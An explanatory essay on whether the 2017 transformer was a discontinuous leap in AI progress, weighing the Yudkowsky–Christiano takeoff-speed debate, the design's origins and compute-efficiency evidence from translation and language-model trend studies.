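# Was the transformer a discontinuous breakthrough or one incremental step in AI progress?

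## The transformer and the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

The transformer is a type of neural network for processing sequences such as text. Researchers at Google published the design in 2017, and nearly all of today's large language models use some version of it. People who argue about how suddenly advanced AI will arrive use it as a test case. If the transformer made AI abruptly better, another new design could do the same, perhaps with little warning. If it was one more step in a series of steady improvements, that is some evidence that later progress will be steady too.

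Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued over this in September 2021. Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, expects AI to pass very quickly from modest to overwhelming capability at some point. Christiano, who helped develop ways to train AI systems from human feedback, expects a more gradual course. He still gave the fast version about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Both call the transition "takeoff". Its speed matters for safety work because a slow takeoff would give people time to test weaker systems and governments time to react, while safety methods would have to be ready before a fast one.

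### How a transformer differs from an LSTM

Before 2017 the leading networks for language were LSTMs, short for "long short-term memory". An LSTM processes a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, its state, which summarises the text so far. At each token, components called gates set how much of the old state to erase, how much new information to write in, and how much to pass on as output. The state has a fixed size, so a long passage must fit into the same space as a short one. Each state also depends on the one before it, so the computer must work through the text in order.

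Attention lets a network bypass the fixed-size summary. For the token it is processing, the network computes a list of numbers called a query. It also computes a key and a value for every token it can draw on. It scores each key against the query, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In the sentence "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a trained network can give "trophy" a high weight when processing "it", however many words lie between them. Researchers had been adding attention to LSTMs for some years before 2017.

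The transformer removed the LSTM's running state and kept the attention. Each layer applies self-attention, which gives each token a weighted average of information from tokens in the same text, and then passes each token through a small feedforward network. The average ignores word order, so the model also takes each token's position as input.

This helped mainly in training. The whole text is available during training, so a transformer can compute its predictions for every token in a 1,000-token text at once, using large matrix multiplications that graphics chips do very fast. An LSTM needs 1,000 sequential steps, which leave much of the chip idle. Transformers lose this advantage when they generate new text, because they also produce it one token at a time. Another drawback is that attention compares each token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length.

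### Measuring a jump

"Compute" here means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Loss and perplexity both measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test passage. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20, or a loss of about 3.0, is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

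The compute-equivalent gain of an innovation is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given performance:

gain at loss L = (compute the old method needs to reach L) ÷ (compute the new method needs to reach L)

In a discussion with Yudkowsky on 14 September 2021, Christiano proposed tracking how fast the compute required for a fixed task falls over time, and predicted that Yudkowsky would not like the idea. Yudkowsky answered that it would be "a cool thing to measure" but was not obviously relevant to anything important. On this kind of measure, if an LSTM takes 10 units of compute to reach some loss and a transformer takes 2, the gain is fivefold. The measure counts operations but not how quickly a chip performs them, so it leaves out a benefit of the transformer's parallel training, which lets a laboratory perform more operations per hour on the same hardware.

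A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend on a stated measure, and its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the old rate of progress. If a test score had been rising by one point a year and a new system scores five points above the trend line, the discontinuity is five years. Gains in compute efficiency can be converted to years in the same way, given a rate of ordinary progress. *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* uses an OpenAI estimate that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 16 months. At that rate, a fourfold gain is worth 32 months, a tenfold gain about four and a half years, and a hundredfold gain nearly nine years. The estimate comes from image recognition, so the conversion is rough for text.

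### The case for jumps and the case against

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He argued in part that powerful AI is unlikely to depend on one missing ingredient, a "secret sauce". He wrote that past applications of AI had "a relatively small loading on key-insights", and asked those who disagreed for examples. Yudkowsky worked through the essay on 14 September and offered several, including nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading human players of Go. In response to the line about key insights, he wrote, without elaborating, "Transformers as the key to text prediction?"

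His general argument does not depend on that example. Yudkowsky took Christiano to be arguing that an earlier system with 19 of the 20 ideas a later one needs should have had nearly 95% of the later one's ability, or at least a good fraction of its effect on the world. He called this inference invalid. He said that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go performance, and that no cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas had carried a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. He granted that anyone looking back will always find precursors and some quantity that changed smoothly, but he denied that these smooth quantities are the ones people care about. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rate of progress never changes, but the step from 5 to 15 yields a paper in a minor journal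 and the step from 66 to 200 transforms society.

Christiano claimed that whatever the decisive prototype does, earlier systems will have done practically the same thing somewhat worse. He did not defend the inference from shared parts. When Yudkowsky asked whether he meant to rule out a decisive prototype with no profitable predecessor containing 90% of the technology, he replied that he had no strong view. A list of the transformer's borrowed components therefore cannot settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky had already allowed for borrowed components. Performance before and after 2017 is much more direct evidence.

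Christiano asked whether graphs of loss against model size would look distinctive as AI reached what Yudkowsky called the core of generality. Yudkowsky asked in return whether adding transformers to such graphs made them jump in an interesting way. Christiano said "Not really", but admitted that he had only one good graph in mind and was partly predicting what a proper check would find. He thought transformers helped significantly on the tasks of their day, but that the step was not huge compared with the gains from continuing to enlarge models. He added that transformers had arrived before people began testing on the tasks where they help most. Yudkowsky replied that it would hardly contradict his view if a decisive technology at first made no great difference on established tasks and then scaled much faster on some that few people were watching. He would therefore give less weight than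 Christiano to the absence of a jump on 2017 benchmarks.

Christiano expects smooth progress for an economic reason. When few people work on a problem, easy improvements remain, and a small team can make a large leap. As a field attracts more money and people, researchers make the easy improvements, and it becomes harder for any one idea to beat everything the rest of the field has found. On 24 September he named AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, and the transformer as big wins by groups that were small relative to their fields. He thought the transformer was a much smaller win than AlexNet, and expected later wins to keep shrinking. He thought AlphaGo fit the same account, because the best Go programs had come from individual programmers until a large laboratory started working on the problem.

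On 22 September he said that he would reject the move from LSTM to transformer as an example of a great leap from a clever idea, because "the quantitative effect size isn't that big". He added that he would have been surprised if such a change had made the difference between a method that was not scaling and one that was. The size of leap that would surprise him was also falling, and within a few years even the equivalent of a fourfold gain from one clever innovation would be "very surprising". Two days later he explained that he would be surprised if a clever idea did more good than spending four times as much on compute. At the OpenAI rate, a fourfold gain takes less than three years of ordinary progress, so this was a strict prediction. He first guessed that the transformer would have fallen below this threshold, but after looking at the translation results in the 2017 paper, he conceded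 that it had easily exceeded it.

Yudkowsky replied, "I do expect more wins that big". He believed that many more ideas on the level of the transformer remained to be found, though he was less sure that anyone was being paid to look for them. He also doubted that enlarging existing designs would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. He said AGI would take at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four.

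Both men saw that they needed to clarify the terms of their disagreement. Yudkowsky asked whether a single idea plus six months of engineering would count as one innovation. He also asked how Christiano would treat an idea that was only slightly better than its rivals when first demonstrated, but four or ten times as efficient after a couple of years and several additions. Christiano answered that an innovation counts if the work of finding it is small relative to all the work already done on the problem. This criterion works for a startup that finds a tenfold improvement. It is less useful for an idea that becomes powerful only as other people refine it, and researchers have refined the transformer a great deal since 2017.

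Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what happens as compute grows. Yudkowsky said he would be more surprised if a new method matched the old results with a tenth of the compute than if an old method could not match the new one even with ten times the compute. If an innovation is scale-invariant, giving the same compute-equivalent gain at every scale, these two findings are equivalent. They differ if the gain changes with the amount of compute. In Yudkowsky's view, techniques saturate, and more compute stops helping until someone finds a new technique. He guessed that the best designs from before the transformer, enlarged to the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, would "probably just flatly not work" or level off. Christiano did not think this would be strong evidence. He said that almost anything developed at one scale works badly when pushed far beyond it, and that people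 who scale a method up usually find the many adjustments it needs. He would therefore want a comparison with an LSTM that engineers had spent the same years improving, but no such LSTM exists.

Other participants saw the transformer as part of the trend. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied the economics of advanced AI, held that progress in software had not been "drastically jumpy", by which he meant ten years of gains in one year. He said that huge kinks in the loss graphs for automated programming or competition mathematics would persuade him that he was living in Yudkowsky's world, if they came from a local discovery with much more impact than the transformer. Yudkowsky doubted that sharp drops in loss required a discovery very much bigger than the transformer. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, remarked that past trends in software already include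 the transformer, so anyone who extends those trends is counting on future inventions of its size. If Yudkowsky expected nothing larger, she was not sure that they disagreed.

Cotra's point holds for averages. A trend line drawn through several jumps will get the long-run pace about right but miss the year of the next jump, and for safety the timing may matter more than the pace. The trend also leaves open whether future inventions will be the same size as past ones, which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

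Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasts rest on different views of how research effort is distributed. Christiano expects enormous sums to go into every technology that matters for advanced AI, leaving little room for a small group to pull far ahead. Yudkowsky objected that total spending in an industry is a poor guide to spending on the specific work that leads to the next discovery. The Wright brothers' aeroplane came from a tiny part of all the work on vehicles, and according to Yudkowsky, no comparable team with corporate hardware was trying to build a system just like AlphaGo. Christiano could reply that few people were working in either area at the time, and that he too expects leaps under those conditions. Machine translation, the field in which the transformer appeared, is a harder case for him. He thought companies were still not taking it very seriously, though more so than in 2016,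 and said that a tenfold reduction in the compute needed for it within the following year would count significantly against his view.

### The exchange about "big insights"

Later on 24 September, after Yudkowsky had said that AGI needed at least one more big insight, Christiano asked him in quick succession whether transformers were a big insight and whether adding soft attention, the weighted averaging described above, to LSTMs was one. Yudkowsky wrote that it was "hard to deliver a verdict of history there", and then, in a separate message, "no". It is unclear from the exchange whether the "no" answers the first question, the second, or both.

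Yudkowsky's example of a big insight was the discovery of how to train networks with many layers without the signals inside them exploding or dying away. Christiano thought that this looked like an accumulation of small insights, mostly developed in different places, and listed several, including attention's advantage over LSTMs. He described the transformer's history as a lot like taking the LSTM out of an LSTM with attention. Yudkowsky agreed that the history of deep training was complicated, and said that it did not strongly favour either man's view because the insight had taken time to show its effects. He later added that, as far as he knew, there had been no insight of similar size since. He probably meant the insight about training deep networks, in which case he ranked the transformer below it.

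In the same passage he also claimed that the many inventions that advanced deep learning had not immediately produced huge jumps in capability in their inventors' hands, with "the possible exception of transformers". He qualified this further, noting that researchers in earlier years made fewer careful comparisons with the best existing systems, so a jump could have gone unrecorded. Christiano still thought the transformer was a significantly smaller jump than earlier improvements.

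Yudkowsky said that the transformer may have brought an immediate jump, but gave at best a doubtful answer on whether it was a deep insight. He did not go as far in these conversations as to say it was both a sharp jump and a single deep insight, and his position did not require him to. On his account of AlphaGo, a modest addition to known methods can have a large effect, and the transformer, assembled from familiar parts, could be another example. Christiano can also separate the size of the effect from the depth of the idea, since he regarded the idea as a small step but was surprised by the size of the translation result.

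### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

The two also looked for events that would show, well before AGI, which of them was closer to the truth. One candidate was a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. Yudkowsky's view allows AI to find such a proof while the economy carries on as before, whereas Christiano expects economic output to grow as AI becomes more capable. On 22 September Christiano put the chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world economic growth of 7% a year at one in three. Yudkowsky, who suspected that the problem might suit existing techniques unusually well, put the chance of a proof before AI ends the world at about 40% if the end was five years away and 65% if it was much further off. Two days later Christiano said that a proof would not be very surprising, because 7% growth would come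 late in AI's development and leave plenty of time for the mathematics first. He thought jumps in performance were probably better evidence.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it by working with Anthropic's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof does little to settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because Christiano had already said that such a proof would not surprise him much. His odds were also for an automated proof, while Torres describes months of work under expert guidance in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). In a post that Mowshowitz reproduced in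 *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Yudkowsky treats the result as a warning that the same methods could make AI better at building AI, and does not mention the transformer.

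## How the transformer was invented and how new it was

Researchers had published most of the transformer's parts by the end of 2016, several of them for other purposes. Attention came from machine translation. Early neural translation systems used two recurrent networks: an encoder that compressed the source sentence into one list of numbers, and a decoder that wrote the translation from that list. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio gave the decoder access to the encoder's state for every source word and had it reweight those states before writing each new word.

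In 2014, attention raised the BLEU score of translation models trained on sentences of up to 50 words from 17.8 to 26.8, according to Notes by Lex's *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. BLEU, the usual score for machine translation, measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Moses, an older system that relied on phrase statistics, still scored 33.3, and the best attention model beat it only on sentences without unknown words. The transformer later beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by just over two points, a much smaller gain than attention's nine, though the 2014 baseline was weak and the languages were different.

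Two other parts of the transformer made deep networks easier to train. A residual connection, which Kaiming He and colleagues developed for image recognition, adds a layer's input to its output. The layer then only has to learn a correction, and the training signal has a direct path back to earlier layers. Layer normalisation, which Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2016, rescales the numbers inside a layer to a steady average and spread. Both are part of the long effort to train deep networks, which Yudkowsky gave as his example of a big insight.

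Self-attention also predates the transformer. In 2016 Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata used attention within a single text, but inside an LSTM. The same year Ankur Parikh and three colleagues at Google, including Jakob Uszkoreit, built a model without recurrence for a narrower task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. It matched words across the two sentences with attention and small feedforward networks. Although it ignored word order, it set a record with almost ten times fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than earlier models.

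Other groups were trying to avoid slow sequential training by using convolutional networks, which compute each position from a window of its neighbours and can handle all positions at once. DeepMind's ByteNet appeared in 2016 and Facebook's ConvS2S in May 2017, a month before the transformer. Like the transformer, ConvS2S used attention between decoder and encoder and took each word's position as an input. Its weakness was that information from a distant word had to pass through many layers, and the number of steps grew in proportion to the distance. In ByteNet, it grew with the logarithm of the distance.

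### What the 2017 paper added

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues described what they believed was the first model to turn one sequence into another using self-attention alone, without recurrence or convolution. Self-attention connects any two words in one step, however far apart they are. The base version of the model has six encoder layers and six decoder layers. Each encoder layer has one attention block. Each decoder layer has a second, which attends to the source sentence, much as decoders with attention already did in 2014.

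Two changes to attention itself were new. Multi-head attention runs eight smaller attention operations side by side in each block, so that the network can track several relationships at once instead of blending them into one average. The other change concerns the scores:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Each score is a sum of d products, so if the components are independent with variance one, the score has variance d. With d = 64, scores above 8 or below −8 are common. Softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one token, and the training signal almost vanishes. Dividing the scores by √64 = 8 brings their variance back to one. Bahdanau's group had used a small network to compute the scores, but this version needs only matrix multiplication, which is much faster.

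Vaswani and colleagues also altered the base model piece by piece and measured translation quality on a development set:

| Change to the base model | BLEU | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | |
| One attention head instead of eight | 24.9 | −0.9 |
| Keys of length 16 instead of 64 | 25.1 | −0.7 |
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 | −2.1 |
| No dropout | 24.6 | −1.2 |
| Learned position codes instead of fixed sine waves | 25.7 | −0.1 |
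| Larger model, trained three times as long | 26.4 | +0.6 |

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent memorisation, was already a standard technique. Removing it did more harm than using a single attention head, so in these tests an existing technique mattered at least as much as the paper's own multi-head attention. The team did not try recurrent layers in place of self-attention, and it kept the residual connections, normalisation and scaling factor in every version. The experiments therefore measured the effect of refinements, not of the central decision to drop recurrence.

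Christiano's summary, that the transformer is roughly an LSTM with attention with the LSTM taken out, can be checked against the translation system Google introduced in 2016. That system had deep stacks of LSTM layers, residual connections, and attention from decoder to encoder. Without the LSTMs, its decoder could still use the source words, but the words of a sentence could not influence one another and the network would have no information about their order. The transformer's designers solved these problems by adding self-attention in every layer and position codes. Christiano is right that little in the result was unfamiliar to the field, but his summary omits that attention, previously an aid to recurrent networks, now replaced them in relating the words of a sentence to one another. Few people had tried this, and nobody had shown that it worked for translation.

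### How the authors describe the work

A note in the paper lists each author's contribution. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. Noam Shazeer proposed the scaled scores, the multiple heads and the position codes. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones tested many variants. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez wrote a new software library that, according to the note, greatly improved the results.

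The original idea needed more work before it beat LSTMs. Uszkoreit told *Wired* in 2024 that the early models only matched them, and the team was stuck there until Shazeer joined and wrote his own version. Had the team stopped at the first working version, it would have had a faster network of ordinary quality. Some of the later progress came from removing parts. Jones recalled at a 2024 panel, which NVIDIA hosted and wrote up, that the team did this to see how much worse the model would get, and "to our surprise it started getting better". This history is close to the case Yudkowsky raised when he asked whether one idea plus six months of engineering counts as a single innovation.

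Speed was the original aim. In BlockTempo's Chinese translation of the same panel, Polosukhin says that a system for reading search results had to process many documents quickly, which recurrent networks could not do. Uszkoreit adds that Google could generate training data far faster than it could train its most advanced networks.

At a conference in Munich in January 2026, Jones said that he no longer considered the transformer an architectural breakthrough but "actually an engineering breakthrough", according to Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026). He pointed out that recurrent networks already had the same components, and said the team had looked at Google's AI chips and asked how to push data through them as fast as possible. He put the gain at a thousandfold for a batch of a thousand words, but that figure counts only sequential steps. The practical gain was far smaller,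 with *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), the announcement on Google's research blog, reporting training up to ten times faster.

Jones also thinks the transformer's effect on the field was abrupt. In an October 2025 talk, covered in VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*, he recalled researchers endlessly adjusting recurrent networks for small gains until the transformer made that work seem irrelevant. Even a rearrangement of known parts can make a rival line of research obsolete. He said the project grew out of lunchtime conversations and whiteboard sketches, with no pressure from management, and that "we didn't actually have a good idea" at the start.

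The paper announces plans to extend the model to images, audio and video, and Gomez said at the 2024 panel that handling every type of data had been the goal from "day zero". Neither the paper nor the announcement predicts that companies would train the same design on vastly more text and get general-purpose language models. Gomez told VentureBeat, in *Attention is All You Need creators look beyond Transformers at Nvidia GTC*, that he had hoped for something better than the transformer since the day after the team submitted the paper.

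### Schmidhuber's priority claim

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who invented the LSTM with Sepp Hochreiter, traces the idea back much further. In 1991 he described a "fast weight programmer", a pair of networks in which one, the slow network, learns to change the weights of the other as it reads a sequence. At each step t the slow network produces two lists of numbers, which in today's terms are a key k and a value v. Their outer product, a table of every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k, goes into the fast network's weight matrix W. The fast network then applies W to its input, which plays the part of the query q:

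W(t) = W(t−1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ

output(t) = W(t) q(t) = Σ v(i) [k(i) · q(t)], summed over all steps i up to t

The sum on the right is attention without softmax. It weights each past value in proportion to how closely its key matches the current query. Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed this kind of linear attention for transformers in 2020 to save computation, and Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber described its equivalence to fast weights in 2021. The equivalence is exact when linear attention leaves out the step that makes the weights add up to one.

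It does not extend to the attention in the 2017 paper. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, and no matrix of fixed size can reproduce the resulting sum for every possible query. A transformer therefore keeps all the earlier keys and values, so its memory grows with the text. A fast weight matrix, like an LSTM's memory, stays the same size. With keys of length 64, the matrix can store at most 64 associations before they start to interfere. The 1991 system also lacked multiple heads and deep stacks of layers with residual connections, and Schmidhuber could test it only on very small problems.

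Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to Schmidhuber's priority claims in general in a 2022 interview with ZDNet. He said it was wrong to give all the credit to the first person to have an idea, when others had to make it work on a toy problem, then on a real one, and then put it to use. There is also little sign that Schmidhuber's work on fast weights directly influenced the transformer, since Vaswani and colleagues cite him for the LSTM but not for fast weights. Still, a method mathematically close to attention existed for more than two decades without changing the field, which suggests that hardware, data and engineering determined when the idea became valuable.

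### What would have happened without it

The age of the transformer's parts doesn't settle whether someone else would soon have found it. In a comment on the published transcript of the 2021 discussion, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer known for his essays on scaling up neural networks, objected to Christiano's refusal to count the move from LSTM to transformer as a great leap. He argued that recurrent networks had stopped benefiting from extra size at around 100 million parameters and were not "a tweak or two away" from transformers. In his alternative history, OpenAI spends $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, sees it fail, and gives up. The later large models and the investment behind them never arrive, and language modelling becomes a mature technology. He thought one could observe this counterfactual "by simply looking", because no recurrent network had continued the trend.

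Christiano replied that the outcome depended on what other researchers would have done and how well it would have worked, which nobody can observe. He also asked what Branwen was removing from history. LSTMs with attention were already popular by 2017, so in Branwen's alternative history, either attention never caught on, or everyone used it between sentences and nobody thought of using it within one. Christiano found both possibilities implausible. He agreed that transformers were "a big deal", but called Branwen's account a bad guess and offered to bet on related questions.

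Christiano has the stronger argument here. The absence of large recurrent networks after 2017 is weak evidence about what would have happened without the transformer. As Jones recalled, the transformer made work on recurrent networks seem pointless, and people stopped looking for ways to improve them. In the year before the paper, at least three groups were building translation models without recurrence, others were applying attention within sentences, and all of them had the same reason to use their chips better. Researchers did later build recurrent networks that train in parallel, though they had the transformer as an example. Shazeer did not think recurrent networks were a dead end. At the 2024 panel, he compared them to the steam engine and said the industrial revolution could have run on steam, but "it would just have been a pain".

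Rediscovery might still have taken a while. Uszkoreit's team had the right idea but at first only matched the LSTM, and another group could easily have given up at that point. Branwen writes in *You Could Have Invented Transformers* that the design came out of "a huge amount of trial-and-error". I would guess that a delay of a year or two was more likely than an immediate substitute or a permanent stall.

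A delay could also have made the jump larger. Branwen pointed out that the longer the field went without the better design, the more computing power would have been available to use with it once someone found it. Christiano agreed that takeoff would be fast if existing methods stalled at 10²⁵ operations while researchers were already using 10³⁰, and a new method then brought more than a tenfold gain. He denied that the transformer was an example. He also expected laboratories to have done most of the feasible scaling up before the last stage of progress towards advanced AI, which would leave little unused computing power for a late discovery.

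## What published results and trend data show about a jump in 2017

### The translation results

The strongest published evidence for a jump comes from translation. Christiano read the results as showing that the transformer needed about 100 times less compute for English to German and 10 times less for English to French, which persuaded him that it had passed his fourfold threshold. He accepted this as evidence against his view, but said there were many other data points to consider. He added that if teams of 10 to 20 people were still getting hundredfold speedups as advanced AI approached, the world would be very different from the one he expected.

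For each system, Vaswani and colleagues listed a BLEU score and an estimate of training compute. These are the main figures for English to German:

| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of base transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 LSTM system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 7 |
| Google's 2016 LSTM system, ensemble | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 55 |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 23 |
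| LSTM with a mixture of experts | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 6 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 7 |

The largest ratio is 1.8 × 10²⁰ ÷ 3.3 × 10¹⁸, or about 55, so Christiano's 100 was a rough reading. The 55 comes from comparing the transformer with an ensemble, a set of models that researchers train separately and whose predictions they average. The ensembles in the table took about eight times as much compute to train as the single models and score 1.2 to 1.7 points higher, so the ratio counts the compute for all eight copies of the older design. Against single models, the ratio falls to between three and seven. Those models scored at least a point lower than the base transformer, so the smaller ratios understate the gain. Calculating a proper compute-equivalent gain would require knowing how much compute an older design needed to match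 the base transformer's score of 27.3, which the paper doesn't report.

Yudkowsky had advised Christiano to have someone check the surprising number. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist did so in a comment on the published transcript, and got answers ranging from "no speedup" to more than 300 times. Dividing BLEU by compute made the small transformer look 6 to 40 times better than earlier systems and the large one only 1 to 6 times better. The same measure made the small transformer look six times better than the large one, mostly because each extra point of BLEU takes more compute than the last. Nostalgebraist then tried to allow for diminishing returns, and got a gain of about 5 times for German and 100 to 300 times for French. The comparison was still uneven, because the transformer's extra compute went into a larger model and the older systems' went into more copies of the model.

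Nostalgebraist called ensembling a very inefficient way to use compute, but admitted that this criticism would be much weaker if ensembling had improved older designs more than enlarging them did. The German results leave that possibility open, because the transformer gained only 1.1 points from seven times more compute, which is no better than the return on ensembling. For French, it gained 3.7 points, far more than the ensembles did. A multiplier that varies this much between two language pairs is a poor basis for a general claim about the transformer.

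The compute figures are also estimates. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the number of chips and a fixed speed for each type of chip. This method counted idle time as computation, so it overstated the operations used by any LSTM that left its chips partly idle. Some of the transformer's apparent reduction in operations was therefore a gain in speed.

### Jumps measured in years

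AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for discontinuities in the history of technology, measuring each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled. By 2020, its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) had found ten events that caused a robust jump of more than 100 years of progress on at least one measure, and 53 that caused smaller or less certain jumps. The jump from nuclear weapons equaled about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. The researchers chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps, so their counts overstate how common jumps are in technology generally. Even so, large robust jumps made up only 14% of total progress on average in the 38 trends they studied.

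None of the 21 completed case studies covers the transformer. The two that concern AI found no jump of more than ten years' progress, either in chess programs between 1984 and 2018 or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared, although the image recognition competition data went back only two years. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to put the chance of a large discontinuity from AGI above the very low base rate for all technologies. It calls the question open and acknowledges not having examined other AI progress especially closely. It would raise its estimate if recent AI had produced a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been working to improve.

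Translation was such a measure, but the transformer would probably not have met AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a substantial jump. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 16 months, ten years of progress is a 180-fold gain, which is larger than even Christiano's reading of the German results. A ten-year jump requires a much larger gain in a fast-moving field than in bridge building. AI Impacts' research is therefore of little use for judging the fourfold or tenfold gains that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about.

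### The Penn Treebank trend

In the 2021 online discussion, the forecasting researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the transformer had made little visible difference to text prediction. He pointed to Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text long used to test language models. The best scores had improved fairly smoothly since at least 2014, and continued to do so at about the same rate through late 2017 and 2018, as the first transformer language models appeared. Barnett allowed that progress might have been slower before 2013, when his main data began. He thought GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger transformer from 2020, was one or two years ahead of the trend.

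The smooth trend in Penn Treebank scores through 2018 is weaker evidence against a jump than it looks, because LSTMs were still setting the records. The training set has only about a million words, and researchers were finding better ways to stop LSTMs from memorising it. Transformers pulled clearly ahead on this test once OpenAI had trained them on far more text from elsewhere. The 2017 and 2018 scores are some evidence that the older approach had not reached its limit, but they don't measure how much the transformer added.

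Gwern Branwen objected to using the trend at all. He wrote that "Progress is made out of stacked sigmoids", meaning S-shaped curves that level off. A long trend continues only if someone finds the next method before the current one stalls, so a straight line could consist entirely of breakthroughs. He also thought perplexity didn't measure what mattered about GPT-3, such as its ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. He said nobody had predicted from the curve which abilities would appear at which score.

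Barnett replied that he claimed only that GPT-3's measured performance had been predictable. He found it a little suspicious that the quantities that changed smoothly were easy to measure and the ones that jumped were not. He also cited Google chatbot research in which human ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were rose linearly as perplexity fell. Christiano offered to make predictions about benchmarks, jobs or revenue, and asked for another measure if those were wrong. Yudkowsky sided with Branwen, but agreed that the kind of milestones he cared about were hard to define in advance.

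Branwen's argument does not support the claim of a jump on the benchmark itself. If each new method arrives in time to keep the trend steady, none of them is a discontinuity on that measure, however much the trend depends on them. His point about abilities is a stronger objection to Barnett's case, since a small gain in perplexity can matter a great deal if it makes a model useful for something new.

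### A scaling law for a decade of language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed a much larger set of results. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They collected more than 400 language models and found the details they needed for 231, which spanned 2012 to 2023: the publication date, the number of parameters N, the amount of training data D, and perplexity on Penn Treebank or one of two Wikipedia datasets. They began with a scaling law that DeepMind researchers had fitted to transformers in 2022:

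L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, E is the part that no amount of size or data can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then augmented the law by replacing N and D with "effective" values that grow with the publication year Y:

N_eff = N × exp[a(Y − Y₀)]

D_eff = D × exp[b(Y − Y₀)]

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which algorithms improve. A newer model therefore performs as if it were larger and had been trained on more data. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so if effective size and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months.

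Ho and colleagues also found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. From 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms, although no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. The estimate is very uncertain. The preprint's summary gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, while the version presented at the NeurIPS conference gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The intervals differ mainly because the first comes from the team's preferred statistical model and the second pools results from many models. Algorithms would become 64 times more efficient each year with a halving time of 2 months and 1.5 times more efficient with one of 22 months, though the team doubted the fastest rates.

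They also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for better performance between algorithms and scale. The method averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. Larger models and more data accounted for 60 to 95% of the gains, and algorithms for 5 to 40%. About 80% of the improvement between an LSTM from 2016 and a transformer from 2018 came from extra parameters. However, the law they used has no separate term for the transformer, so the calculation could attribute only two years of average progress to the new architecture. The split also doesn't show how much of the growth in model size was possible because transformers were faster to train.

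#### The transformer's share

In their preprint, Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's own contribution by adding a constant that lowers the predicted loss for every transformer by the same proportion. Using data on 103 transformers and 127 other models, they estimated this reduction at 4.6%. Their figures imply that doubling compute cuts loss by only about 1.6%, so a 4.6% reduction matches the effect of nearly three doublings. This gives a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

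Algorithmic gains multiply, so the transformer's share of the total is a ratio of logarithms:

log(7) ÷ log(20,000) ≈ 1.95 ÷ 9.90 ≈ 20%

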